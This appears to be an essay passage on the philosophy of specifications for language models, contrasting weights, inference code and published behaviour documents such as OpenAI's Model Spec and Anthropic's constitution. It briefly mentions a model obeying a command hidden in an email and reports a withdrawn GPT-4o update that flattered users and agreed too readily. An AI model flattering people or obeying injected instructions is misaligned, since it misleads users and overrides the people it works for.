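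Philosophers of computing call a computation that goes wrong a *miscomputation*, and they need a standard for correct computation. Raymond Turner argued in *Specification* (2011) that a specification is whatever people use as that standard. If a machine disagrees with its specification, the machine is wrong, whereas a scientific theory that disagrees with the world is itself wrong. A document is a specification because of its role, not its form, so the same text could be a description in one setting and a specification in another.

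A model's weights are not the standard for judging its replies. If they were the specification of its behaviour, any reply that the inference code computed correctly from them would be correct by definition. Nobody treats a false date, an insult or a backdoor that opens a user's files as correct on those grounds.

The weights and the architecture together provide a standard for judging inference code. When the fault in the TPU software dropped the most probable token, the engineers could call it an error because the weights and the architecture fixed which token should have come first. This standard is awkward to apply to the Feynman test. Exact arithmetic would give one reply at temperature 0, but every real computer only approximates it, so by a strict reading at least 79 of the 80 different replies were miscomputed. Yet a reader would find nothing wrong with either birthplace given, Queens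 or New York City, since Queens is part of the city.

In *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), Floridi, Fresco and Primiero ask whether a program can break down. They separate *dysfunction*, in which an artefact fails to do what it is supposed to do, from *misfunction*, in which it may do its job but also has unwanted effects. A car can do either, but a program, considered as a design rather than an installed copy, cannot wear out or come off the production line with a part missing. They conclude that a program may misfunction in a limited way but cannot dysfunction, because an apparent breakdown is a mistake in the design.

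Weights fit this account in one respect. Copies of a weight file are identical and don't age, so a false answer computed correctly is a flaw in the model rather than a breakdown of one copy. But the account attributes such flaws to the program's designers, and nobody chose the individual weights. People can still be at fault for the data, the training objective or the decision to release the model, but establishing this requires a statement of what the model was for.

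For simple tasks, labelled test examples can specify the intended behaviour. General chat models need more, and some developers now publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its *Model Spec* in May 2024. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of the developer who builds a product, and the developer's instructions above the user's. By default, quoted text, attached files and tool output have no authority. The document thus prescribes the separation of instructions from data that Zverev and colleagues found lacking in earlier models. This gives OpenAI a basis for calling it a mistake when a model obeys a command hidden in an email.

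In April 2025, OpenAI applied such a standard to its own weights. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The *Model Spec* already prohibited this behaviour. As far as anyone reported, the inference code was working properly, and the weights determined the flattering replies as exactly as they would have determined frank ones.

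Anthropic calls the document that specifies Claude's behaviour a constitution. The version published in January 2026 describes the character and values that the company wants Claude to have, and devotes more space to reasons than to rules. Anthropic also uses the document in training. In a method it introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and is then trained on the revised answers. A constitution can therefore help to produce the weights as well as prescribe behaviour. If an operator copied part of it into a system prompt, that text would also help to determine the model's replies.

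These roles are distinct even when one document has all of them. Training on a principle does not guarantee that the model follows it, and when the model departs from it, the principle remains the standard and the weights need correcting. But a document in plain language leaves many cases open. It may call for honesty and kindness without specifying how to tell a beginner that a poem is bad. Two careful readers could then disagree about whether a reply was an error, and they could not settle the disagreement by examining the weights or the training data.
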